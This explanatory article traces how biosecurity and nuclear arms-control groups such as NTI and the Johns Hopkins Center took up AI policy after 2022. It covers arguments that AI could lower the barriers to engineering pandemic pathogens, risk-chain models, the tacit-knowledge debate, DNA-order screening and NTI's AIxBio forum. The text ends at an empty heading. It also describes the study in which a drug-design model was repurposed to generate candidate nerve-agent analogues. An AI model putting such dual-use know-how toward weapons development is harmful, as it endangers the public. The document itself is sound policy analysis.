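# How biosecurity and nuclear arms-control organizations entered AI policy after 2022

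## The organizations and their work before AI

Biosecurity is the work of keeping dangerous biological material from causing harm, whether through an accident or an attack. Nuclear arms control aims to limit nuclear weapons and the chance that anyone will use them. Both fields have had their own institutes, journals and lobbyists for decades. In the year or so after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, several of these organizations began to publish reports, testify and hold meetings on artificial intelligence (AI). The main ones are the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Arms Control Association, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. They worried mainly that AI might help someone start a pandemic and that governments might give it too large a role in controlling nuclear weapons.

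All four organizations had built their reputations on work outside computing before they turned to AI. The Center and the Nuclear Threat Initiative also already had methods for handling biological research that can do harm as well as good.

### Four organizations

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is the oldest of these organizations. By its own account, its founders in 1945 were Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Eugene Rabinowitch and University of Chicago scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. They felt that they "could not remain aloof to the consequences of their work." Two years later it introduced the Doomsday Clock, designed by the painter Martyl Langsdorf, on which midnight represents catastrophe. The Bulletin is mainly a publisher, with a free website and a magazine that comes out every two months, as its *It is now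 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) explains. Well before chatbots, it had expanded its coverage from nuclear weapons to climate change and "disruptive technologies." Its standing in 2022 rested on the Clock and on the scientists who publicly supported it. The Bulletin's *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023) counts ten Nobel laureates on its Board of Sponsors.

Former officials built the Arms Control Association, which began in 1971 as a project of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, and became independent the next year. Its first board chair, William Foster, had helped negotiate the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1968 Nonproliferation Treaty. The second chair, Gerard Smith, had been the chief American negotiator of the 1972 agreements with the Soviet Union on missiles and missile defense. The Association publishes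 the monthly journal *Arms Control Today*, briefs reporters, and openly lobbies Congress.

The Arms Control Association has a mixed lobbying record, and its *50 Years of History and Accomplishments* includes some of the defeats. In the late 1990s the Association failed to win Senate approval for a complete ban on nuclear tests. In 2020, by its own account, it led a successful effort in Congress to block money for new test explosions. It then gathered support for extending New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the two presidents agreed to an extension in February 2021. The MacArthur Foundation, which gave the Association a large grant in 2011, described the group's impact as "disproportionate to its small size."

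The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has its roots in public health. D. A. Henderson, who had directed the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded it in 1998 to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. The Center produces policy research and a scholarly journal, *Health Security*, but it is best known for tabletop exercises, in which participants act out decisions in an invented outbreak. The most famous, Dark Winter, imagined a smallpox attack on the United States. The Center's *Our History* describes the exercise as highly influential in the government's decision to buy a national stockpile of smallpox vaccine. That may well be right, but the exercise took place in June 2001 and someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists that autumn, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the attacks.

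The Center also took part in the debate over "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities such as easier spread, and it counts itself among those who brought about a pause in federal funding for them. It published an early working paper that defined "global catastrophic biological risks," a category well beyond ordinary outbreaks. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was also a major funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI. The Center had received over $40 million from the foundation by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, an entry on a website of the effective altruism movement.

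The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is the youngest of the four. Former senator Sam Nunn, who had chaired the Armed Services Committee for eight years, announced it in January 2001 with CNN founder Ted Turner and former deputy secretary of energy Charles Curtis. Turner promised $250 million over five years, according to LittleSis' *Ted Turner has/had a position (Founder) at Nuclear Threat Initiative*, a database entry that summarizes a Washington Post report. NTI's first task was to safeguard nuclear weapons and the material for making them in the former Soviet Union. Its remit also covered biological and chemical weapons from the start.

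NTI owed much of its reputation to its founders' access to governments, and some of it to how its staff work. They look for a gap that no existing body fills, then build a tool or an institution to fill it. In an interview that NTI published for its twentieth anniversary, its president, Joan Rohlfing, gives two nuclear examples: the World Institute for Nuclear Security, which spreads good practice among the people who guard nuclear material, and the NTI Nuclear Security Index, which scores countries on how well they protect it. NTI's biology team, NTI | bio, later worked in much the same way.

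### Dual-use science and the limits of a treaty

"Dual-use" describes knowledge or tools that have both beneficial and harmful uses. The term comes from arms control, where it meant civilian technology with military uses. In biology, the beneficial and harmful uses overlap unusually closely. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) points out that some of the methods used to weaken a virus for a live vaccine also have offensive applications.

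The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the main international law on the subject, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but permits research for peaceful or protective purposes. The legality of an experiment can therefore depend on the experimenters' intent, which is difficult for outsiders to establish. The Convention also has no verification system, so no inspectors visit laboratories to check that states comply. Governments negotiated over such a system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Compliance is easier to verify in nuclear arms control because international inspectors can count and track uranium and plutonium.

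The Soviet Union was one of the original sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history until the early 1990s. The program employed more than 60,000 people. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

A National Research Council committee considered it futile to lock up dangerous pathogens and techniques the way governments lock up fissile material, because the knowledge, equipment and skills had already spread around the world. Most of the pathogens also occur in nature. Biosecurity specialists therefore put much of their effort into the points where someone could still question the work: the committees that review experiments, the journals that publish them and the companies that sell the materials. They later looked for similar points in the development of AI.

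### The seven "experiments of concern"

The National Research Council is the working arm of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. Its 2004 study followed the anthrax letters and the alarm they caused about biologists themselves, since officials suspected an American microbiologist. NTI says that it funded the study. The committee, under the geneticist Gerald Fink, named seven kinds of experiment that should receive expert review before anyone carries them out, or at least before anyone publishes them in full. They are experiments that would:

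- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change the range of species that a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The review would have worked in stages. A researcher would state on an existing form whether a project fell under one of the seven headings. The institution's biosafety committee, which already reviewed gene-splicing work, would weigh benefit against danger and either clear the project or send it to a national panel at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. The hardest cases could go to the agency's director. Journals would voluntarily run their own checks before publication. A new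 national advisory board would connect biologists with security officials and keep the list up to date.

*Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the committee expected most work in these fields to go ahead in the open. It would have stopped only the few experiments that could serve as a roadmap for terrorists, or moved them into secret laboratories. The committee preferred self-governance because regulation works best when a rule can clearly define what it covers, and nobody could define dual-use research that clearly. Some scientists still objected because they thought oversight would not work or feared it would delay research on treatments.

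The government created the advisory board, naming it the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The study had acknowledged weaknesses. It dealt only with microbes, and the National Research Council warned that American oversight would "ultimately afford little protection if it is not adopted internationally." But its approach lasted. Reviewers had a short list of dangerous outcomes to look for and could leave the rest of biology alone. A May 2025 paper from the Johns Hopkins Center on "dual-use capabilities of concern" in AI models for biology used almost the same vocabulary as in 2004.

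### The 2018 initiative and the screening of DNA orders

By 2018, reading, writing and editing DNA had become cheaper and far more common. On October 29 of that year, NTI launched the Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with money from Open Philanthropy, which was thus funding both biosecurity organizations before either had a program on AI. Participants included the Wellcome Trust, the World Economic Forum and the World Health Organization. NTI reported at the time that they started from the premise that biotechnology was moving faster than governments could oversee it, so researchers, companies and investors would have to take on some of the oversight.

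They took up five ideas: a shared system to prevent illicit gene synthesis, financial incentives for investors, standards for research funders, insurance incentives, and seals of approval for careful institutions. Two of these clearly led to results that NTI lists in its 2026 account of the initiative. The Bio Funders Compact helps funders spot proposals that need extra safety review, and the Common Mechanism is a tool for screening DNA orders. The account also mentions commitments from scientific publishers, but not insurance or seals of approval.

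The Common Mechanism supports synthesis screening, which means checking DNA orders, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. Biologists rarely build long pieces of DNA by hand. They send a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Screening matters because an order is one of the points at which a design on a computer becomes physical material, and the supplier can still refuse the order. DNA orders later became central to the argument about AI.

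When NTI began on the tool, no national government required this check. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group whose firms held an estimated 80 percent of the market, did it voluntarily. NTI concluded that about one order in five probably went unscreened, which assumes that hardly any firms outside the group screened. The price of DNA was also falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly the same, which put companies that screened at a growing disadvantage to competitors that did not.

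NTI and the World Economic Forum therefore brought together specialists from industry, universities and government to develop software that any supplier could afford. The software looks for sequences of concern, finds the closest match among regulated pathogens, and identifies harmless genes (Wheeler, 2024, *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The last step matters because dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with safe ones, and a tool that flagged every shared gene would be of little use to a busy company.

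NTI set up a separate organization in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), to distribute the software. It announced IBBIS on February 15, 2024, alongside the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defense and foreign-policy officials (NTI, 2024). By then AI was part of NTI's case for the project, and in the announcement NTI said that AI makes biological risks worse. But the project had grown out of the 2018 initiative and concern about cheap DNA.

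### What AI added to the vocabulary

The biological side of the debate is mainly about two kinds of AI system. *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), NTI's first large report on the subject, gives the standard definitions of both. One is the large language model, a general AI system that learns mainly from human text, such as the one ChatGPT runs on. Such a model can explain a laboratory method to someone with no training, but it can also present false information convincingly.

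A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Carter and colleagues reserve the name for models that produce designs to a user's specification, such as a protein that binds to a chosen molecule. In wider use, it also covers models that only predict, such as AlphaFold 2, which works out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. In 2023 these tools were mostly for specialists, though anyone could download many of them for free. The organizations use "AIxBio" for the whole area where AI and the life sciences meet.

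On the nuclear side, the recurring term is NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications). It covers the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the networks leaders use to confer, and the channels that carry a launch order to the forces. AI could be used in many parts of this system, including the analysis of warning data, without being given the decision to fire.

### When each organization took up AI

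The Arms Control Association was the first of these organizations to enter AI policy, and chatbots seem to have had little to do with it. In 2021 it had started a project with the European Leadership Network, a London-based security think tank, on new military technologies, including weapons that select and attack targets on their own. On February 7, 2023, ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, it published *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023), a report by Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security studies. The report covered autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons and automated systems for battlefield decisions. The worry was that these technologies could lead to the accidental or premature use of nuclear weapons in a crisis. *New Report Examines Effects of Emerging Military Technologies on Strategic Stability* (Arms Control Association, 2023) describes the motive as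 concern that the major powers were rushing to turn these technologies into weapons before considering the consequences. The association published a second report on emerging technologies in May.

NTI's biosecurity team began its work on AI with the new language models and design tools. It interviewed more than 30 experts, held an online workshop in August 2023, and released its report in London on October 30, on the margins of the British government's AI Safety Summit. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI the same day. NTI presented its findings at an event on Capitol Hill on November 8.

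Also on November 8, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security testified on AI in health care. The testimony is the earliest entry in the dated list of work on the Center's *AIxBio* page. On December 19, the Center published the main points of a meeting it had held on AI and biotechnology. It was concerned that the new models could make it easier to recreate extinct viruses or to build new ones able to start a pandemic. By February 2024, in response to government requests, the Center was advising a federal agency on how to carry out the biological parts of Biden's order.

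The change is easiest to date at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, because it issues a Doomsday Clock statement every January. Earlier statements had touched on military AI. In January 2023, when the Bulletin's main concern was Russia's invasion of Ukraine, its release on the new Clock setting listed disinformation, surveillance and threats to satellites under technology, and did not mention AI. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, and some prominent researchers began to speak publicly of AI as a threat to human existence. The Bulletin's *A moment of historic danger* (2024) named the advance of generative AI, which produces text or images, as the most significant development in disruptive technology in the past year. It also called the idea of an existential risk "highly contested," and reported that other experts thought such talk drew attention away from harms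 AI was already causing.

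## The argument that AI could help cause a man-made pandemic

The argument that drew the biosecurity organizations to AI is that many people may want to cause mass harm, but few have the skill to do it with biology, and AI lowers the skill they need. More people would then make serious attempts, more of the attempts would succeed, and one success could be enough to start a pandemic.

### Motive and skill

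Biological attacks have been very rare. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in early 2026, the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, are still the deadliest such attack in modern American history. People who accept the argument think attacks are rare because those who want to kill large numbers of strangers are seldom trained biologists. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an EA Forum essay, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to the limits of technology, and predicts that plenty of people would be willing to attack if the means were widely available.

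Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if it were easy. A country of 100 million people would have about 100 such people. If it also had 100,000 trained specialists, and training were unrelated to motive, the chance that any of the 100 was a specialist would be about one in ten. Nearly all the would-be attackers would lack the skill to act, so a tool that gave it to them would greatly increase the danger.

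Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made this case in an essay that Transformer quotes. He worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it." He also thinks AI could let people who already have expertise do more damage.

The argument is about biology in particular because pathogens multiply. Unlike a bomb, which does its damage once, a contagious virus can spread far beyond the people it first infects. "Even relatively mild pandemic viruses can kill more people than any nuclear device," the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt writes in a passage quoted in Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023). People can accept the argument without thinking that any given attempt is likely to work, because a small yearly chance of millions of deaths is still a large expected loss.

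Versions of this view have reached mainstream security policy. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), says that abilities once confined to state programs are increasingly available to others. It attributes this to cheaper DNA and laboratory automation as well as AI.

The premise about motive is hard to check. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skill does not necessarily make someone want to use it. She is surely right, but the rarity of attacks is also consistent with the argument. If only one person in a million is willing to attack, we should expect to find no attackers among a few hundred thousand specialists.

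### Two routes to harm

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink split the argument by type of AI system. Sandbrink argued that language models give more people access to existing dangers, while "biological design tools", Sandbrink's term, let skilled people create new ones. Sandbrink was then a doctoral researcher at Oxford funded by Open Philanthropy, which also funded NTI's biosecurity team and the Johns Hopkins Center.

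A language model could help a less skilled person in ways that a search engine cannot. It can combine scattered sources, explain them at the reader's level and raise points the reader did not know to ask about. Future models might also help people work out why an experiment failed, or direct laboratory robots. Sandbrink's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose biological weapons program failed even though a virologist with a doctorate led it. A chatbot might have supplied some of the understanding the cult lacked, though Sandbrink acknowledges that the program had other problems. The example doesn't quite fit the argument about less skilled people, because the person AI would have helped had advanced training.

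Through the second route, AI could make the worst case more severe. Some biologists think that evolution forces a trade-off in natural pathogens between how easily they spread and how badly they harm their hosts. A good enough design tool might overcome this trade-off, and Sandbrink thought the resulting pathogen could be worse than anything found in nature. Design tools might also make biological weapons more predictable, and so more attractive to governments that had found them too unreliable to use.

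Language models alone would bring known dangers within reach of more people, while design tools alone would give the same few experts access to worse ones. Used together, they might give many people access to those worse dangers. Sandbrink called these risks "still largely speculative" and left open whether the chatbots of 2023 were any more useful for learning than a search engine.

For now, design tools are hard for outsiders to use. Transformer's writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of the results. But Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects AI agents to start running these tools for people and explaining the output in plain language. If so, the two routes will merge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological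 tools in 76 countries, and developers released almost as many of them in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. According to Transformer, Moulange's think tank and the research institute RAND found that the potentially dangerous tools are no harder to obtain than the harmless ones.

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) questions whether design tools raise the ceiling. It says there is no reason to think AI would produce a design that older methods could not eventually reach through trial and error. On this view, AI would only save time, and it might not do even that. In one case the paper describes, a machine-learning method outperformed a traditional one nearly 29-fold, but the team had spent more than a year developing it. The version that did best on that task also did worst on a very similar one.

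Speed can matter a great deal in practice, though, because a small group can make only so many attempts. The evidence has also changed since 2024. In March 2025 the US National Academies examined three uses of AI: designing single biological molecules such as toxins, modifying known pathogens, and designing viruses from scratch. They judged the first possible with current or near-term tools, according to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*. Researchers have since used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

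### The drug-design model run in reverse

Sandbrink's opening example of what AI design can do comes from chemistry and predates ChatGPT. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, had software called MegaSyn that generated new drug molecules. They normally used toxicity data to steer it away from molecules likely to harm patients. As a thought experiment on misuse, they instead used it to search for toxic molecules similar to a notorious nerve agent. In less than six hours, on an ordinary 2015 computer, it generated about 40,000 substances. These included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

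The study appeared in March 2022. King's College London, a co-author's university, said in its statement *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) that the study should be a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to find drugs. The study did show clearly that if a model can predict harm accurately enough to avoid it, someone can easily switch it to seeking harm.

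But the result was a list of molecules on a computer. The researchers did not make or test them, so the toxicity was only a prediction. In a critical response, *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) quotes their own phrase, "virtual potential toxic molecules," and remarks that the world already had enough chemical weapons. Someone who cannot make the known ones does gain little from thousands more. The researchers were also professionals using their own company's software, so the study does not show what an amateur could do. And toxic chemicals do not spread from person to person, so the study has no direct bearing on pandemics.

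Journalists still use the example of the 40,000 molecules in stories about biology. It appears in the second half of the headline of *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (roughly, "the day AI gives birth to biological weapons"), a Japanese article MIT Technology Review published in September 2026. According to the article's summary, quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are enough.

### The risk chain

How much extra skill matters depends on which step was stopping people. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson offered a simple way to think about this in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), written before chatbots entered the debate. They pictured an attack as a chain of steps from intent to release, and an attacker has to get through every one. In its simplest form, the model is:

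expected successes = A × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here A is the number of people who try, and each p is the success rate at one of the n steps.

In an example with invented numbers, four steps have success rates of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The product of these rates is 0.001, so if 1,000 people try all four steps, we should expect one to succeed. The table shows how this changes if AI makes some of the steps certain to succeed.

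| Steps that AI makes certain | Product | Expected successes if 1,000 people try |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 1 |
| The first step (0.5) | 0.002 | 2 |
| One of the 0.1 steps | 0.01 | 10 |
| Both of the 0.1 steps | 0.1 | 100 |

Perfect help with the two hardest steps raises the danger a hundredfold, compared with only a doubling for the easiest step. We therefore need to know whether a chatbot is good at the steps where people usually fail, not just whether it is good at biology.

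Sandberg and Nelson mainly asked whether to worry more about the many weak actors or the few strong ones. They assumed that power is very unevenly spread and that more powerful actors do better at each step of an attack. On these assumptions, a strong actor is probably behind any attack that occurs, because each extra step multiplies the strong actor's advantage. With fewer steps, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

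Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 weak actors each pass any given step one time in ten, and a single strong actor passes nine times in ten. With four steps, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for all the weak actors together and about 0.66 for the strong one. With two steps, the figures are 10 and 0.81. This is probably the best formal support for worrying about amateurs with chatbots, but it applies only if AI removes whole steps or makes them trivial.

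*Towards Risk Analysis* concluded in 2024 that AI could not yet reliably help cause a man-made pandemic. It divides the process into six steps and tentatively rates the chance of success at each. It rates success as likely at the three early steps, which involve intentions, plans and data, and unlikely at making and testing a pathogen. If the ratings are right, a chatbot that mainly supplies information helps most with the early steps, where people needed the least help. The paper also warns that nobody has the data to replace these ratings with numbers.

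Treating the steps as independent can give the wrong answer. The formula is true if each p is the success rate among people who have already reached that step. But it assumes independence when we estimate the rates separately, or raise one and leave the others unchanged, as the table does. Suppose the same tenth of people can do both of the hard steps and everyone else can do neither. Each step on its own still has a success rate of 0.1, but the chance of passing both is also 0.1, not 0.01. Making only one of them certain would then achieve nothing, because the same people would still fail the other. Sandberg and Nelson's full model partly addresses this by tying success at each step to the actor's power, but the simple formula does not.

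The steps also affect each other through the attacker's choices. *Towards Risk Analysis* points out that a more dangerous pathogen may be harder to obtain, which lowers the chance of success, and may provoke a stronger public health response, which limits the damage. A can change too, as Sandbrink notes that more people may attempt a laboratory task if AI makes it look easier.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the research institute GovAI tried to put numbers on a chain of this kind. The paper covers only individuals or very small groups who build a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates that if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could build a fairly complex virus, and also helped people plan an attack, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1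 percent. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

In this model, the number of people able to carry out the work grows about elevenfold. The risk grows only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are not specialists and Righetti assumes that specialists are more likely to try. Righetti also doubles the rate at which non-specialists try once AI makes it easier, which is one way to drop the assumption that A stays fixed.

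These estimates all rest on judgment. Righetti's 90 percent range for the higher risk runs from 0.15 percent to about 13 percent a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, with the risk rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Righetti's estimate is also conditional on AI having a large effect.

Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave one of the sharper replies to Sandberg and Nelson in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), published the same year the Center took up AI. He argues that one step in producing a new agent capable of global catastrophe is so much harder than the rest that it determines who can succeed, and that neither AI nor recent biotechnology makes it easier. If he is right, only a well-funded group that set out to do harm could produce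 such an agent. He would therefore put more effort into detecting these groups' programs, which leave large traces, and less into controlling what large numbers of ordinary users can access.

Montague describes Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 paper as attributing most of the risk to amateurs, but they found this only for short chains of steps. For long chains, they and Montague agree that strong actors are the main danger. Sandberg and Nelson also found that the hardest step limits actors the most, so the disagreement is about how hard that step is. On that point, Montague offers reasoning rather than measurements.

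Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since written that the field is "overly focused" on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states and organized groups. Mauroni quotes the passage in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were likewise more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

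### Tacit knowledge and materials

The main objection to this argument is that a lack of skill and materials has stopped people from causing a pandemic, not a lack of information. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. It also takes equipment and supplies, which a chatbot cannot provide.

This dispute is older than AI. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, published in 2014, treated it as a "myth" that new biotechnology would let amateurs make weapons, and quoted a 2003 article that said the home molecular laboratory was "not far off." People have made such forecasts for more than twenty years, and the attacks they feared have not happened. That should make us cautious about the new forecasts, though the earlier tools could not answer a beginner's questions.

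Sandbrink divides tacit knowledge into kinds that AI might affect differently. Chatbots may remain unable to provide muscle memory, such as a steady hand with an instrument. But AI might supply many of the small adjustments that people could put into words but rarely do, and much of the knowledge that is spread across a team of people with different training. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the nonprofit SecureBio, suggested to Transformer that we may call some knowledge tacit only because no person can keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience, though a language model can.

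SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, replied more fully in October 2026. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak say that people use “tacit knowledge” for skills of very different difficulty. The easiest is routine work, where someone follows written instructions and makes fewer mistakes with practice. A beginner can learn the basic manual skills in days with supervision, or weeks without it, and the rest of the routine work in weeks to months. The hardest is expert judgment, such as working out why something failed when the documentation has no answer. This takes years to learn, and Jia and colleagues accept that it is a real barrier for novices. But they say the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational skills. As evidence that these are common, they cite 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students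 who enter a yearly competition in engineering living things.

The distinction is useful and should make people more careful about citing "tacit knowledge" as a single barrier. The claim that basic skills are enough is much harder to assess, because it rests largely on the writers' own laboratory experience and nobody could responsibly publish the details that would prove it. The figures for students also describe people with teachers, working equipment and no need for secrecy, advantages that someone working alone and in hiding would lack.

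The reply may also support the case about AI less than it seems to. If a beginner can learn the necessary skills in a few months from existing resources, AI has less to add, and a lack of motive, planning or materials must explain more of why attacks are rare. Jia and colleagues left the effect of AI to a later post. About a week later, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 trial in which language models had given beginners little measurable help. The models had often given wrong advice, so the beginners' lack of manual skill was not the only problem. A more recent model gave better answers, so the trial may understate what a beginner could do now.

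Obtaining materials is a separate barrier, and screening DNA orders can strengthen it even if the argument over skill remains unsettled. In early 2026, however, American law did not require suppliers to screen orders, according to Transformer. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks ever, and says this makes it very hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what has been stopping people.

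## The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its AIxBio Global Forum

In 2023, NTI interviewed more than 30 experts for its first large report on AI and biology. The experts disagreed about how much AI would help an attacker, and Carter and colleagues did not try to bring them to a consensus. The report first recommended, among six proposals, an international "AI-Bio Forum" where AI developers and biosecurity specialists could work out safeguards together. NTI held the first meeting in April 2024. The forum, now called the AIxBio Global Forum, has issued a public warning and drafted several safeguards, most of which are still proposals or prototypes.

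### The 2023 interviews

Nearly all the experts thought a malicious person could use a language model to learn how to do harm with a pathogen or toxin, but they disagreed about how much that mattered. Several believed a model could quickly bring a newcomer to the level of an undergraduate or even a doctoral student. Others thought it offered very little beyond a search engine, and many laboratory scientists stressed the familiar barriers of skill and equipment.

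People who knew the design tools well were cautious about them. They called a protein-design tool successful if 20 to 50 percent of its designs did what the user wanted, and someone still had to test the candidates in a laboratory. Whole pathogens are much harder to design. Early in the pandemic, scientists had the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 but could not work out from it how easily the virus would spread. Many experts worried more about a nearer problem, that someone could use a protein-design tool to disguise a known toxin. The new version would do the same damage, but DNA suppliers would not recognize its sequence.

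Carter and colleagues wrote the recommendations themselves and did not ask the experts to endorse them. Besides proposing the forum, they wanted governments to find faster ways to make rules and to legally require DNA suppliers to screen orders. They asked developers to adopt existing safeguards, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and controlling who can use them. They also called for research into less proven controls and much more spending on pandemic preparedness.

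They saw design tools as the larger gap. The companies behind the main chatbots were already training them to refuse dangerous requests, and could change the models at any time because they ran them on their own computers. Most design tools came from university laboratories that published them for anyone to download, and a laboratory cannot recall a tool once people have downloaded it. Much of the forum's later work has been about this problem.

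### How the forum works

NTI held the first meeting online on April 10 and 11, 2024. More than 25 people took part, including representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. They wanted countries without advanced AI to have a say in the safeguards. One participant argued that the benefits of AI would take investment but the risks would come without it.

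That June, NTI brought two papers to a meeting of its 2018 biosecurity initiative in Cambridge, England. One set out a research agenda for safeguarding AI in biology, and the other proposed a structure for the forum. The participants backed the plan and suggested pilot projects on design tools. By the autumn the forum had two working groups, and more than 50 experts in total attended their first meetings, according to NTI. The group on design tools took up access controls, ways to screen a tool's inputs and outputs, and a standard record of how a design came about. The other covers risk assessment and "horizon scanning," or looking for technical advances that could change the risk.

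The groups send their work to the full forum for discussion, and NTI publishes the results. The forum can make recommendations but has no authority over companies or governments. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page lists more than 25 members and names the 19 who wanted to make their participation public. They include a Nigerian virologist, an Indian lieutenant general, a biosecurity professor from Tianjin and an executive of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience. Only one of the 19, Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, works for a leading AI developer, though the unnamed members may include others.

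### The July 2025 statement

The forum's best-known product is its two-page *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025). The signatories warn that AI could help more people cause harm with biology and could make the worst attacks more severe, two risks that Sandbrink had distinguished in 2023. They add that AI could weaken defenses, including vaccines, outbreak detection and the screening of DNA orders. They think that without enough safeguards, people might be able to use AI to design pathogens worse than any in nature "within the next few years," though they call the timing uncertain. Their worst case involves a sophisticated attacker.

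The signatories end with a very general request that governments, industry, universities, philanthropy and civil society work together on governance and technical safeguards. They do not propose a law, a deadline or a level of capability at which developers should stop. NTI made its own, more specific requests in the accompanying release, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. It asked governments and private funders to pay for safeguards, life-science funders to consider biosecurity when awarding grants, and governments to promote good practices through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives.

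NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* originally had 40 signatories, and the online list has since grown to 43. They include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the geneticist George Church, former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Esvelt, Nelson and Sandbrink, who had each helped develop the argument about AI and pandemics, also signed. According to a note, affiliations are listed "for identification only" and do not imply institutional endorsement, so Anjali Gopal's signature does not commit Gopal's employer, Anthropic, to anything.

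Many of the signatories were already close to the project. Four of the five people who wrote the 2023 report signed, as did 13 of the 19 publicly named forum members. The list shows that respected people in several countries were willing to endorse NTI's view, but it isn't independent confirmation. NTI has sometimes treated it as stronger evidence than it is. In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, from September 2026, David Stiefel links to the statement to support the claim that most experts had concluded AI would probably lower barriers to biological harm. Most experts may well think so, but a list of people who agreed to sign can't show it. The 2023 interviews are better evidence, and in them interviewees broadly agreed that there was some risk but disagreed about its size.

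The next month NTI took the statement to Geneva, where a working group of governments was discussing how to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, and held a side event on August 13 (NTI, 2025). The three speakers listed in NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) had all signed the statement: Ayodotun Bobadoye of the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, and Nikki Teran, a consultant who works with NTI. Clark had welcomed the delegates by video on August 11, according to CBW Events' *Opening of WG6 and setting the scene for discussion of S&T developments* (2025), an independent daily record of the talks.

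A side event gives a group access to diplomats but is not part of the negotiations. The governments were still negotiating a year later. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes their August 2026 session as the second to last before a 2027 review conference, which will receive their recommendations.

### Managed access to design tools

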